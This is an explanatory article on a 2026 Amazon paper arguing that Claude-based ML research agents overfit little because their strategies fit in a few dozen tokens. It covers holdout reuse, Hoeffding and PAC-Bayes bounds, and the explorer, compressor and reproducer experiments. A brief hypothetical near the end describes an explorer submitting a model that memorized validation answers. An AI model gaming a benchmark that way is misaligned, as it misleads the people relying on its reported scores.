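# Why machine learning research agents overfit so little: Amazon's compression explanation

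## Repeated testing on the same data, and what Amazon reported

A machine learning research agent is a language model that develops other models. It edits the code that trains a model, runs the training, reads the resulting score and decides what to change next, sometimes hundreds of times, and every score comes from the same fixed set of examples. Statisticians have good reason to distrust a score produced this way, because anyone who tries enough variations against one set of examples will eventually find something that suits those examples but does worse on new ones. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), all at Amazon, looked for this effect in agents built on Anthropic's model Claude and found very little of it. They propose that this is because whatever the agents find can usually be described in a few dozen tokens (words or pieces of words),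 and a description that short can contain little information specific to one dataset.

### Training set, validation set and holdout

A model learns its parameters from a training set. A good score on that set proves little, because a large enough model can store the answers, so practitioners keep some data out of training. They use one portion, the validation set, repeatedly to compare candidate models and choose settings. They leave another portion, the holdout (which many papers call the test set), alone until the search is over, and then use it to check whether the results hold. Roth (2026), in *Why don’t machine learning research agents overfit?*, a post on Amazon's science site, writes that held-back data are a fair stand-in for new data only while they stay out of the development process. Once a researcher checks the score, adjusts the training, and checks again, the set has in effect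 become part of the training procedure, as a validation set does by design.

For example, Bertran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained on its 50,000 training images and randomly split its 10,000 test images into 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for the holdout. The agent could get scores only on the validation half. The experimenters' software computed the holdout scores after the run.

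Overfitting here means that a model scores better on the validation set than on new data *from the same source*. A classifier that fails on photographs from a different kind of camera has a different problem. Let R(h) be the average loss of a model h over everything the data source could produce, and R̂(h) its average loss on the validation examples. If ĥ is the model that the agent reports at the end, its overfitting is R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ). Nobody can observe R directly, but the search never depended on the holdout set, so the holdout score is an unbiased estimate of R(ĥ). The practical measure of overfitting is therefore the validation–holdout gap, which is the difference between the validation score and the holdout score.

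A small gap between two scores could be due to chance. At 94% accuracy, roughly what the agents reached on CIFAR-10, a score on 5,000 images has a standard error of about a third of a percentage point, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about half a point. A gap well above half a point, or one that widens as the search continues, would be stronger evidence of overfitting.

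### One turn of the agent's loop

The Amazon agents follow a pattern that Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, made popular in March 2026. His *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a small setup for training a language model, with three files that matter. One prepares the data and computes the score, and it stays fixed during a run. Another, train.py, contains the model and its training procedure, all of which the agent may change. The third contains plain-language instructions from the human. Each training run lasts five minutes, so the agent can run about a hundred experiments overnight. Kahn (2026) reported in *The Karpathy Loop*, a Fortune article, that over two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster. The same changes sped up training of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

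Bertran and colleagues call the agent that searches with validation feedback the explorer. Their instructions to it are headed "autoresearch" and divide the files the same way as Karpathy's setup, though they do not mention him. The explorer first runs the starter code to get a baseline score. It then chooses a change, such as a wider network or a different learning rate, edits train.py, and saves the new version. It trains a model on the training set and submits it for scoring. In the ordinary condition it gets back one number, which it logs with its reasoning. If the score is a new best, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. If the score is worse or the program crashed, it restores the earlier version before trying another idea. The prompt requires at least 15 iterations, and some runs went on for several hundred. Each new best validation score marks a checkpoint, and most of the later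 analysis concerns these checkpoints.

No validation example enters the training data in this loop, but the validation set still affects the result through the decision to keep or revert each edit. Every edit in the final train.py was kept because it did well on those particular examples. The agent also chose each new edit in light of earlier scores on the same validation set, a practice usually called adaptive reuse.

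Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish adaptive reuse from two more familiar problems. Picking the best of several candidates favours those that were lucky, and running many tests gives many chances of error. Both problems would occur even if every round used fresh data, and standard corrections for the number of tests deal with them. But those corrections assume that the candidates do not depend on the data used to score them, and adaptive reuse violates that assumption. In their trial, a small language model proposed changes to a classifier for 200 rounds. Under the worst of the acceptance rules they compared, 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. This percentage does not measure the size of the final gap, which could still be small if most of those changes were nearly harmless.

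### How 500 worthless guesses can score 60%

The gap can be large, as a short calculation shows. Suppose there are 5,000 validation examples, each with a yes or no label, and the agent can submit any rule for answering and learn what fraction the rule gets right. The agent submits 500 rules that are pure noise. Each rule might scramble the input with a different secret number and answer yes if the result is even.

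Every rule scores about 50%. The standard deviation of such a score is 0.5/√5,000, or 0.7 percentage points, so one rule gets 50.6% and another 49.2%. The agent then flips each rule that scored below 50%, swapping its yes and no answers, so the 49.2% rule becomes a 50.8% rule. After the flips, the 500 rules average about 50.56%, or 2,528 right answers each instead of 2,500.

That advantage is tiny, but all 500 rules share it, so it adds up in a majority vote. On average, about 252.8 of the 500 rules now give the right answer on a validation example. The standard deviation of that count is about 11, so the average is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation above half. Under a normal approximation, the majority is therefore correct about 60% of the time. On new examples the rules, flipped or not, have no connection with the labels, and the vote is right half the time. The agent's validation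 accuracy is thus about ten points higher than its accuracy on new examples, even though it has learned nothing about the problem.

The best single rule among the 500 would score only about 52%, so luck in picking a winner accounts for little of this. The rest comes from treating each score as a small measurement of the hidden labels and combining them all. For k submissions and n examples, with k much smaller than n, the vote's advantage over 50% is about √(k/n)/π, so four times as many submissions roughly double it. If the agent had fixed all k rules in advance and only compared them, the error would grow far more slowly, with √(log k / n).

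The trick comes from *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), which was prompted by worries about public leaderboards in machine learning competitions. This version keeps the better guesses and discards the worse ones, and with them half the information. Its score is therefore lower (about 57% after 500 guesses), but the score's lead over chance grows at the same rate. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of them used by the leaderboard. The final submission scored much better than chance on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000, and the attacker did not need to know which labels the leaderboard used. Rounding the published scores to five decimal places did not stop the attack, which works with any scores accurate to about 1/√n. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman and Hardt, 2019) gives √(k/n) as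 the known worst-case rate for any yes/no prediction problem.

In the empirical sciences, the same fault is called p-hacking. An analyst tries one analysis after another on a single dataset until something looks significant. Roth has worked on this problem for years. He helped invent a method, announced in Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), that lets an analyst safely check many adaptively chosen analyses against the same held-back data. So some of the people behind the 2026 paper helped build the theory that makes its findings surprising.

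The calculation gives a worst case, not a forecast, because no sensible agent would submit random guesses and take a vote. But its numbers are realistic. Three of the eight tasks in the Amazon paper had validation sets of 5,000 examples, and a long run produces several hundred submissions. A shortage of attempts therefore can't explain why the agents overfit so little, and we have to look at how they used the scores.

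To rebuild the vote, someone who already had the 500 rules would still need to know which ones to flip. That takes 500 separate yes-or-no facts, all taken from the validation labels, and they can't be summarised more briefly because they are as random as coin tosses.

### The paper and the post

Bertran, Roth and Wu posted their paper on 9 June 2026. All three work at Amazon Responsible AI; Roth is also at the University of Pennsylvania and Wu at Carnegie Mellon University. Their central claim is that winning strategies in ordinary machine learning are short to describe, unlike a list of 500 flips. A winning strategy is usually a handful of familiar choices: a type of network, an optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters), a learning-rate schedule, and a way of handling the data. An expert could pass it on in a line or two, so it has a small description length. Description length is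 the number of bits or tokens needed to specify something to someone with given background knowledge, and a theorem published in 2015 limits how far a model with a short description can overfit.

They tested this by limiting the information that passed from the validation set in two ways. In output compression, a second agent, the compressor, reads the explorer's whole record and condenses the strategy into a short prompt. A fresh agent, the reproducer, gets only that prompt and the training data and must rebuild the model. If the rebuilt model does as well, everything useful the explorer learned from the validation set must have fitted into the prompt. In input compression, the explorer receives only one bit for each submission, indicating whether the model beat the best so far. The researchers call this feedback rule a ladder, after a related mechanism by Blum and Hardt. Neither restriction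 reduced performance much on the eight tasks, which ranged from census tables to image generation and language modelling. In a further test, the researchers pushed agents to overfit by giving them the validation data outright, and the models rebuilt from the short prompt did not reproduce the inflated part of the scores.

Agents are interesting partly because they are convenient to study. Human researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years, and their gains have mostly carried over to fresh data, which is the older puzzle behind the paper. Experimenters can clear an agent's memory and rerun its research by starting a new session, which they can't do with a whole field of human researchers.

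On 10 September 2026, Roth presented the work to a wider audience in a post that makes stronger claims than the paper. According to its summary line, agents, like human research communities, learn strategies that fit in a few tokens, and this compressibility "prevents memorization and explains" why benchmark-driven work keeps producing real progress. One of the listed takeaways goes further: "ML models don't overfit benchmarks". In the paper, the abstract reports "surprisingly little overfitting", and the results "support a description-length explanation".

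The experiments with Claude agents on eight tasks showed that short prompts were mostly enough to rebuild what the agents had found. It is a reasonable inference, but still an inference, that the agents did not overfit because the prompts could be so short. Extending that explanation to several decades of human research is a larger step, and the paper has no experiment to test it. Bertran and colleagues also say that their formal statements "are narrower than the empirical story". In output compression, for example, the guarantee covers the reproducer's model but not the explorer's.

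The body of the post is closer to the paper than to its own summary line. Roth notes that the results are about language-model agents and calls them "strongly suggestive" for human research communities, which seems about right. He also concedes that a language model could get around both restrictions if it had memorized the validation data during its original training. He doubts this happened, because the agents improved gradually and did worse when the prompts became very short. But he says that settling the question will probably require datasets collected after the model's training ended, and the team has not run that experiment.

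## Why a strategy with a short description cannot overfit much

The guarantee behind Amazon's explanation comes from counting. There are few short descriptions, so they can produce only a limited number of models, and probably none of those models has a badly misleading validation score. Bertran and colleagues state this as Theorem 1 and prove it by extending a standard fact about a single model to a list of models.

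### One model, chosen in advance

Take a model h that someone chose without looking at the validation set, and score it on n validation examples. The loss on each example must lie between 0 and 1. For a classifier it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so R̂(h) and R(h) are simply the model's error rates on the validation set and on new data. If the examples are independent draws from one source, R̂(h) behaves like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such a share lands far from its true value:

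P( |R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

P is the probability over the random draw of the validation set, ε is the size of the gap, and the factor 2 allows for gaps in either direction. If we accept a risk δ of failure, setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that is 1.9 percentage points. This is larger than necessary for a good classifier, because the inequality also covers the noisiest case, a model that is right half the time.

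The model that an agent reports at the end of its search does not meet the condition, because the agent arrived at that model using validation scores. The inequality therefore does not apply to it.

### A list of models, with the choice made later

Suppose that before anyone sees the validation data, we fix a finite list M of descriptions and a decoder, a procedure that turns each description m into a model h_m. Let |M| be the number of descriptions. Since no h_m depends on the validation data, Hoeffding's inequality applies to each model separately.

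The chance that at least one of them has a gap above ε is at most the sum of their separate chances. This is the union bound, and here the sum is |M|·2·exp(−2nε²). Setting it equal to δ and solving again gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list satisfies

|R̂(h_m) − R(h_m)| ≤ √( ln(2|M|/δ) / (2n) )

Because this holds for the whole list at once, it holds however a description is chosen from the list. An agent can run 500 experiments and study every score before choosing a description, and the limit still applies to the model decoded from it. The number of experiments does not appear in the formula. Ordinary corrections for multiple testing count only the candidates tested, whereas Theorem 1 counts every candidate the search could have produced, for any possible validation data.

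The list can be long, because only the logarithm of its size matters. At n = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 1.9 points for one model, 3.3 for a thousand, 4.2 for a million and 4.9 for a billion.

### What has to be settled before the data arrive

The theorem requires a list that doesn't depend on the validation data. Otherwise, someone could run the 500-rule vote from the previous section, write down a "list" containing only the winning combination, and claim the 1.9-point limit for a model whose real gap is ten points. An experimenter who tries several permitted prompt lengths and reports the shortest one that worked has also used the validation data to choose the list. To correct for this, the experimenter can name the candidate lengths in advance and divide δ equally among them. With five lengths, this adds only ln 5, or about 1.6, to a numerator that runs into the hundreds for the prompts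 in the Amazon study.

The decoder must also be fixed independently of the validation set. If it could read the validation file, the short prompt "train on the validation set" would permit any amount of overfitting. In the Amazon experiments, the decoder is everything between the prompt and the finished model: the reproducer's language model, its starter code, the training set and the random seeds. Because an agent's behavior varies between runs, Bertran and colleagues treat the training data and all randomness unrelated to the validation set as given, which makes the reproducer a fixed function from prompts to models. The guarantee holds for every possible value of the seeds, so it also holds when they are random. However, if someone ran five reproducers and kept the one with the best validation score, the choice of run would carry information about the validation set and would have to count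 as part of the description.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies this kind of bound to language models that act as judges. Its decoder consists of a frozen base model, a seeded scheme for building a small add-on to that model, a rule for undoing the rounding of the add-on's numbers, and a decompression program. None of these depends on the sample used for the bound, so only the compressed file for the add-on counts towards the description length.

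The decoder can be any size and contain any amount of prior knowledge. Even a language model with knowledge of every common optimizer adds nothing to |M| because, as Roth explains, someone could have written all of that knowledge down without looking at the data. Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang had already used this idea in 2021, with a well-informed referee reading the description.

### How much 32 tokens can hold

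Choosing one description from a list of 2^k takes k bits, so a description's length in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the list's size. Bertran and colleagues do not fix a vocabulary size. If it is 100,000, one token carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, and a 32-token prompt carries at most about 530. Recording 5,000 yes/no labels that follow no pattern takes 5,000 bits, so the prompt has room for about a tenth of them.

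A 530-bit prompt could list the first 530 validation labels, a tenth of the total, and leave the decoder to guess the rest. If the labels were coin tosses, this would score about 55%. Or the decoder could contain 2^530 random answering rules, and the prompt could give the number of the rule that agrees best with the validation labels. That rule would score about 69% on those labels but only 50% on new examples. Nobody could search through so many rules, but the theorem allows unlimited computing, so its limit has to cover this case. For k bits and n labels, the main part of the limit is √(k·ln 2/(2n)). Here that is 19 points, almost exactly the best random rule's advantage over guessing, so no general theorem that counts only bits could give a much smaller limit.

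The 500-rule vote is also consistent with the theorem. Describing its flips takes 500 bits, so the theorem allows a gap of up to 18.7 points, and the actual gap was about ten.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how much a prompt can overfit when it is placed before the questions given to a fixed language model. The gap between the model's performance on n examples and its performance on the whole data source is at most of the order of √(L/n), where L is the length of the prompt in tokens. The researchers also constructed models and data sources for which a long prompt fits the sample and fails almost everywhere else. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 examples, their condition for a 90-point gap is a prompt of about 1,900 tokens, roughly sixty times the length of the Amazon prompts, used with a model built to produce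 such a gap.

### The guarantee for a short prompt

Corollary 2 in the Amazon paper applies the theorem to prompts of at most B tokens from a vocabulary V. There are at most |V|^(B+1) such prompts, counting the shorter ones too, so with probability at least 1 − δ the gap of the rebuilt model is at most

√( ((B+1)·ln|V| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

For B = 32 and |V| = 100,000, the numerator is 33 × 11.51 + 3.69, or about 384. The limits below use δ = 0.05 and three of the validation-set sizes in the study: 5,000 for CIFAR-10, 20,000 for the gene-expression and film-review tasks, and 50,000 for the census task.

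| What the list contains | n = 5,000 | n = 20,000 | n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model fixed in advance | 1.9 points | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Prompts of up to 16 tokens | 14.1 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Prompts of up to 32 tokens | 19.6 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| Prompts of up to 64 tokens | 27.4 | 13.7 | 8.7 |

A rebuilt CIFAR-10 classifier that scores 94% on the validation images is thus guaranteed a true accuracy of at least about 74%. That is well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, but it does not explain well why the gap between validation and true accuracy should be close to zero. At this sample size, the limit would not even rule out the ten-point gap of the 500-rule vote.

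Bertran and colleagues call the bound loose because it treats all strings of 32 tokens as equally likely, although the vast majority are meaningless and their compressor writes in a shorthand built from a much smaller set of choices. They therefore use the token count as a practical proxy for description length that experimenters can vary, and do not rely on the values the formula gives.

The formula requires a loss between 0 and 1. Five of the eight tasks use accuracy, which meets this requirement, but the image-generation, reward-modelling and language-modelling tasks use losses that can exceed 1. In the language-modelling task, neighbouring tokens in a text are also not independent draws, as the formula requires. For these three tasks, the theorem supports the general idea but gives no numerical bound.

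### Giving likely prompts a lower cost

The repair that the paper proposes is to stop treating all prompts alike. Before seeing the validation data, one gives each prompt m a probability p(m), with all the probabilities adding up to at most 1. In the proof of Theorem 1, each description got an equal share of the permitted risk δ. Now prompt m gets the share δ·p(m), and the same calculation leads to

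ε(m) = √( (−ln p(m) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

The more likely a prompt was beforehand, the tighter its limit. If every prompt has probability 1/|M|, the formula reduces to Theorem 1. Statisticians call guarantees of this type PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC for "probably approximately correct") and call p the prior.

An efficient code describes m in −log₂ p(m) bits, so the limit still depends on description length, but with a better code than one fixed-length number per token. A code can also supply a prior, because the values 2^(−length) add up to at most 1 if no codeword is the beginning of another. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* takes its prior from code lengths because the ideal shortest description of a model is uncomputable, while the length of any actual encoding is easy to measure.

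A language model is an obvious source of p(m) for text because it assigns a probability to each next token. In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tried this with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. Writing one short text per class turns CLIP into a classifier. The researchers used handwritten texts and also texts found by a greedy search, which went through a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens and kept whichever token most improved the score on the training images. The training images served the same role as the validation set in the Amazon study. A separate language model, LLaMA-7B, supplied the prior p(m).

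On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the handwritten texts had a test error of 25.6%. Counting all possible texts guaranteed an error of at most 44.8%, and using the language-model prior lowered this limit to 31.9%. On CIFAR-10, the best texts from the greedy search had a test error of 2.8%. The guaranteed limit was 12.8% by counting and 6.3% with the prior. When the researchers replaced some of the training labels with random ones, the search did not fit the noise, and accuracy fell on both the training and test images.

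These bounds are unusually close to the actual error, partly because the samples are large. With only 20 images per class, the error bound for CIFAR-10 rose to 63.4%, while the actual error was 13.8%. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, report that a plain language-model prior gives no useful guarantee below about 1,000 examples. To address this, they put text about the task before the prompt when measuring its probability. The question "Does this input contain hate speech?" took about 57 bits to encode on its own and about 39 bits after a sentence explaining that the prompt was for detecting hate speech (taking their log-likelihoods as natural logarithms).

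If a strategy prompt could be encoded in 60 bits, the Amazon guarantee would tighten to a limit of 6.7 points at n = 5,000 and 2.1 points at n = 50,000. Sixty bits is roughly enough to encode that six-word question, or eight settings with about 180 equally likely values each. (The formula that Akinwande and colleagues use has slightly different constants and gives 7.4 points at n = 5,000.) These limits would rule out a ten-point gap like the one the vote produced, with the usual 5% risk of error.

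The 60 bits are an assumption, however, and perhaps too low. A compressor working under a token limit leaves out whatever a knowledgeable reader could predict, so each remaining token is harder to predict than a word in an ordinary sentence. At 8 bits per token, a 32-token prompt would take 256 bits, and the limit at n = 5,000 would be 13.5 points. A prior built from the task description and examples of the shorthand from unrelated tasks should give a tighter limit, provided nobody tuned it on the explorer's records. Bertran and colleagues leave open how to build such a prior, so nobody knows yet how many bits their prompts would take.

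### Where the argument comes from

The link between short descriptions and good models is much older than language models. In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, Rissanen (1978) observed that the number of digits needed to write down a series of measurements depends on the model assumed for them, and proposed choosing the model that makes the description shortest. This grew into the general rule that Roos gives in *Minimum Description Length Principle*, which counts the model's complexity towards the total. Under that rule, a model that merely stores the data gains nothing, because the stored copy is as long as the data.

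Rissanen used the length of a description of the data to choose between models, whereas Theorem 1 uses the length of a description of the strategy alone to limit how wrong a score can be. Dwork, Feldman, Roth and three colleagues took the step to adaptive reuse in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They considered an analyst who runs one procedure on a dataset, looks at the output and then chooses the next procedure for the same data. If the earlier outputs take k bits in all, the analyst could have seen at most 2^k different outputs, which lead to at most 2^k next analyses. If each of those analyses, fixed in advance, would go wrong with probability at most β, then the one the analyst actually chooses goes wrong with probability at most 2^k·β.

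This is the union bound in a more general form. "Going wrong" can mean any kind of error, such as a false correlation or a bad choice of variables, and the result needs no assumption about the source of the data. The bits from successive steps add up. Dwork and colleagues remark that everyone already knew from Occam's razor that short hypotheses are safer. Their own observation was that short outputs also reveal less about the dataset, which protects whatever analysis comes next. Smith (2017) surveys the field in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* and describes the common theme as limiting the information that earlier stages reveal.

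The Amazon paper cites two companion papers by the same six researchers for Theorem 1. One of them, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), refers readers to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* for the argument from description length. It also notes that Blum and Hardt's analysis of competition leaderboards depends on the length of the feedback record. Bertran and colleagues use the same approach for their one-bit experiment.

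### The model that the guarantee covers

Corollary 2 covers only the reproducer's model, because the explorer's came out of a long exchange with the validation set and need not appear on any short list. (The one-bit experiment has a separate bound that does cover the explorer's own models.)

The guarantee for the reproducer's model does not carry over to the explorer's model, as an artificial example shows. Suppose an explorer finds a sound training recipe and reaches 90% with it, but then submits a different model, which has stored the right answers to 90% of the validation examples and guesses on everything else. The compressor passes on the sound recipe, and the reproducer also reaches 90%. The two validation scores match and the guarantee for the reproducer's model is valid, yet the explorer's model is useless on new data. Agents that see only scores could not do this directly. Still,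 the example shows why Bertran and colleagues treat a match as evidence that the explorer's strategy was compressible, but do not apply the confidence interval to the explorer's model. A match does establish that there is a model with about the explorer's validation score whose true accuracy lies within the stated limit.

A small gap does not mean a model is good. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a short description and hardly any gap, but it is useless. The theorem does not establish whether any short prompt leads to a strong model. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own bounds, which rely on CLIP having learned useful features in its original training and cannot explain how it learned them. A shorter prompt is therefore an improvement only if the rebuilt model stays nearly as accurate. At 5,000 examples, going from 32 tokens to 16 lowers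 the limit on the gap from 19.6 points to 14.1, so the shorter prompt gives a better guarantee only if it lowers validation accuracy by less than 5.5 points.

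## Passing the strategy to a fresh agent in a few dozen tokens

Whether 32 tokens are enough to rebuild a good model is an empirical question, so Bertran and colleagues tested it in their output-compression experiment. The explorer, compressor and reproducer are all instances of Claude Opus running in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude edit files and run programs.

### From the explorer's log to a short prompt

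The explorer works with ordinary numerical scores, and its instructions are bland: "Try a range of approaches. Let the metric decide." The researchers chose this wording to avoid pushing the agent towards exploiting the validation set. On tasks that need GPUs, each training run may take five to ten minutes.

Every checkpoint then goes to the compressor, including the first, which is the first model the explorer had scored. The compressor reads the explorer's notes, its table of results, the best training script and the file that prepares the data. It then writes one version of the strategy in at most 64 tokens and another in at most 32. Its instructions describe the reader as "an expert ML agent" and call for shorthand such as "Ridge C=10 poly2", which stands for a regularized linear model on squared and multiplied features, with the penalty setting at 10. The compressor should include every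 specific value the explorer discovered that fits within the limit. It may not include model weights or anything else the size of a dataset.

The compressor can put its draft through up to four rounds of auditing. In each round, an auditor agent compares the draft with the explorer's code and looks for missing or ambiguous details. Another agent does a dry run by writing training code from the draft alone, which reveals misreadings. Software then cuts the final text at 64 or 32 tokens, so the length limit holds even if the compressor miscounts. Because this can remove the end of the text, the compressor's instructions advise it to put the most important information first.

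This is a lot of help for one short message, and some of the helpers have seen the explorer's full record. The help doesn't weaken the theoretical guarantee, but it affects how to read the token counts. Roth compares the arrangement to the film *Memento*, in which a man who cannot form new memories leaves notes for himself. The writer and the reader are the same model, and the dry runs let the writer check how the reader will interpret each abbreviation. So 32 tokens is the length of an edited note between two copies of Claude. A human engineer or a different language model might need a longer note.

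### The reproducer's workspace

The reproducer works in a separate directory that contains a blank training script, a list of permitted packages, a module that loads the training set and saves the finished model, and, for some tasks, a script for submitting GPU jobs. The directory omits the usual data file, prepare.py, because that file contains the scoring function. It also omits the validation examples and the explorer's code and notes.

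The reproducer is instructed to implement the strategy, check that the program runs, and then stop. It may make up to three attempts, but it may not try several random seeds or tune any settings. If the prompt mentions using validation data, the reproducer must ignore that part. The experimenters' software then scores the saved model on both the validation set and the holdout, and the reproducer never receives the scores.

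The reproducer can't access the missing files, but only an instruction stops it from tuning. If it tuned anyway, it could use only training data, so the guarantee would still hold. But its model might then match the explorer's because of its own search, which would make the prompt look more informative than it was.

### Results on eight tasks

A checkpoint counts as reproduced if the new model's validation score is no more than 5% (relative) worse than the explorer's. For example, if the explorer reached 80% accuracy, the reproducer needs at least 76%. Each task had the same number of passes with 64 tokens as with 32.

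| Dataset | Task | Score | Validation set | Checkpoints reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | Income above $50,000, from census answers | Accuracy | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Gene-Expr | Classifying synthetic samples with 20,000 features | Accuracy | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| SST-2 | Positive or negative film reviews | Accuracy | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs in 10 classes | Accuracy | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
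| ImageNet-1K | Photographs in 1,000 classes | Accuracy | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| CIFAR-100 Diffusion | Generating images by removing noise | Squared error | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| HH-RLHF | Which of two chatbot replies people preferred | Log-loss | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| WikiText-103 | Predicting Wikipedia text | Bits per byte | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

In total, 38 of the 41 checkpoints (92.7%) passed at each budget. The explorer's validation and holdout scores also stayed close throughout the search on all eight tasks, which is the direct evidence that the agents overfitted little. The reproduction results are evidence about why they overfitted so little.

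All three failures at each budget were in image classification, and Bertran and colleagues attribute them to details that the short prompts left out. That may be right, but doubling the budget from 32 to 64 tokens did not raise the number of passes on either task. If the only problem had been a few settings that didn't fit, at least one more checkpoint should have passed with the longer prompts. Some of what made the explorer's code good may be hard to describe as settings. For instance, the ImageNet models had to train from scratch in ten minutes on eight graphics processors, so their accuracy probably depended partly on how efficiently the code loaded and processed images, which a list of layers and learning rates doesn't specify. The failures may also have been bad luck, since each prompt in this part of the study went to a single reproducer.

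It is safer to treat the 41 checkpoints as eight case studies than as 41 independent tests. Even the long searches produced only four to eight checkpoints per task, and the explorer usually built each new best model by editing the last one, so successive prompts describe much the same recipe. The case studies are also small, with only a few minutes of training, which leaves little room for complicated recipes. The results don't show whether the recipe for a large commercial model, with all its rules for collecting and cleaning data, would fit into 32 tokens or even 3,000.

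### What the prompts contain

The paper prints three of the 64-token prompts, all from checkpoints that the reproducer matched. The one for film reviews is in nearly normal English. It names DistilBERT, a small language model that anyone can download already trained, and lists the settings for training it further on the reviews: the optimizer AdamW, a learning rate of 0.00002, batches of 32 and a few others. Most of the classifier's knowledge of English comes with the download, so the prompt can supply it just by naming the model.

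For CIFAR-10, the prompt describes a plain image network with four convolutional layers, which look for local patterns, followed by a hidden layer of 256 units. The prompt ends with "No augmentation, no LR schedule." Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, such as mirrored ones, and an LR schedule changes the learning rate during training. Most engineers would now include both without being asked, so the compressor had to use tokens to rule them out. The recipe presumably comes from an early checkpoint, before the explorer had added them.

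This shows a weakness in the one-sided pass mark. A reproducer that overlooked the last line and used augmentation anyway would probably have built a better model than the explorer's and passed. At early checkpoints, then, a pass can come from Claude's good default practices as easily as from the prompt. The prompt could also have left out the hidden layer's 4,096 inputs, which the reproducer could have worked out. The network halves a 32-by-32 image twice, to 8 by 8, and has 64 channels at that point, which gives 8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096.

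The prompt for WikiText-103 is much denser, with about 25 settings. It starts with "12L 768 6h128 rope rmsn nobias", which means twelve layers, a width of 768, six attention heads of 128 dimensions each, rotary position embeddings to encode word order, a particular method of rescaling activations, and no constant terms in the linear layers. Later items, such as "sc15", "altVEg" and "x0L.1", are harder to follow.

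These abbreviations make sense to someone who knows nanochat, Karpathy's public code for training small language models. The nanochat documentation on Mintlify describes a smooth cap that keeps the model's output scores between −15 and 15, which fits "sc15". It also describes "value embeddings", extra vectors for each token that a gate mixes into the attention step in alternating layers ("altVEg"). Every layer also blends in a little of the original input, in a proportion that starts at 0.1 and changes during training ("x0L.1"). The rest of the prompt is mostly about optimization, with separate learning rates for the weight matrices ("muon.1"), the input embeddings ("e1") and the output layer ("u.008"). The *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026) includes these rates among the adjustable constants. The last two items, "wu5" and "cd60", are probably the percentages of the run spent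 warming up and cooling down the learning rate.

Nearly all the architecture in this prompt matches nanochat's defaults, including the twelve layers, six heads and width of 768. Bertran and colleagues describe the explorer's language model as having about 30 non-default choices, but these choices can't have been new to the field. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, entrants in a public contest to train a small language model quickly were already using rotary embeddings, value embeddings, the Muon optimizer and several of the other items by July 2025. The explorer may have found the combination in its starter code, remembered it or arrived at it by trial. In each case, a short label is enough for a reader who has seen the same code.

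### A language-model recipe in sixteen tokens

On WikiText-103, the researchers had the compressor describe one of the explorer's strategies under tighter and tighter limits, from 64 tokens down to 4. Five separate reproducers worked from each prompt. The researchers then measured each model's holdout loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text using the model's predictions, where lower is better. The average loss stayed level with the explorer's down to 16 tokens and rose sharply at 8.

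Roth prints both of the prompts on either side of the drop. The one with 16 tokens reads "QKn 12L768 Mu .1 R² b2M 4x", and the one with 8 reads "12L768 Mu .1 R²". Both specify twelve layers, a width of 768, the Muon optimizer with a learning rate of 0.1, and squared ReLU, a simple function that sets negative values to zero and squares the rest. The shorter prompt leaves out three things:

- QK normalization ("QKn"), which rescales the vectors that the model compares in its attention step. Wang (2026) explains that it keeps the results of those comparisons from growing out of control.
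- The batch size ("b2M"), meaning that the model processes two million tokens before each update of its parameters.
- The size of the feed-forward block ("4x"), a part of each layer that is four times as wide as the rest.

The 16-token prompt specifies only eight settings, so it omits most of the recipe's 30 unusual choices, yet the reproducers still achieved the recipe's performance. They may have picked the same values for the missing settings on their own, or they may have picked other values that made no difference. The loss alone can't distinguish between these possibilities, but comparing the reproducers' scripts with the explorer's could. If the missing settings made no difference, the explorer's recipe was longer than it needed to be, and the part that mattered was very short. If they did matter, the reproducers must have supplied them from what Claude already knows about training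 language models.

It is also unclear which of the three lost items caused the drop, because the compressor removed them together. The feed-forward size is the least likely cause, since four times the width is nanochat's standard value and a reproducer would probably have chosen it anyway. The batch size is a more likely cause. Mintlify's guide to training nanochat gives a reference batch of 524,288 tokens for a twelve-layer model, a quarter of what the explorer used, and scales learning rates with the square root of the batch size. By that rule, a rate of 0.1 at two million tokens would correspond to about 0.05 at half a million. A reproducer that received "Mu .1" without "b2M" might therefore have used a learning rate too high for its batch size, without QK normalization to keep training stable.

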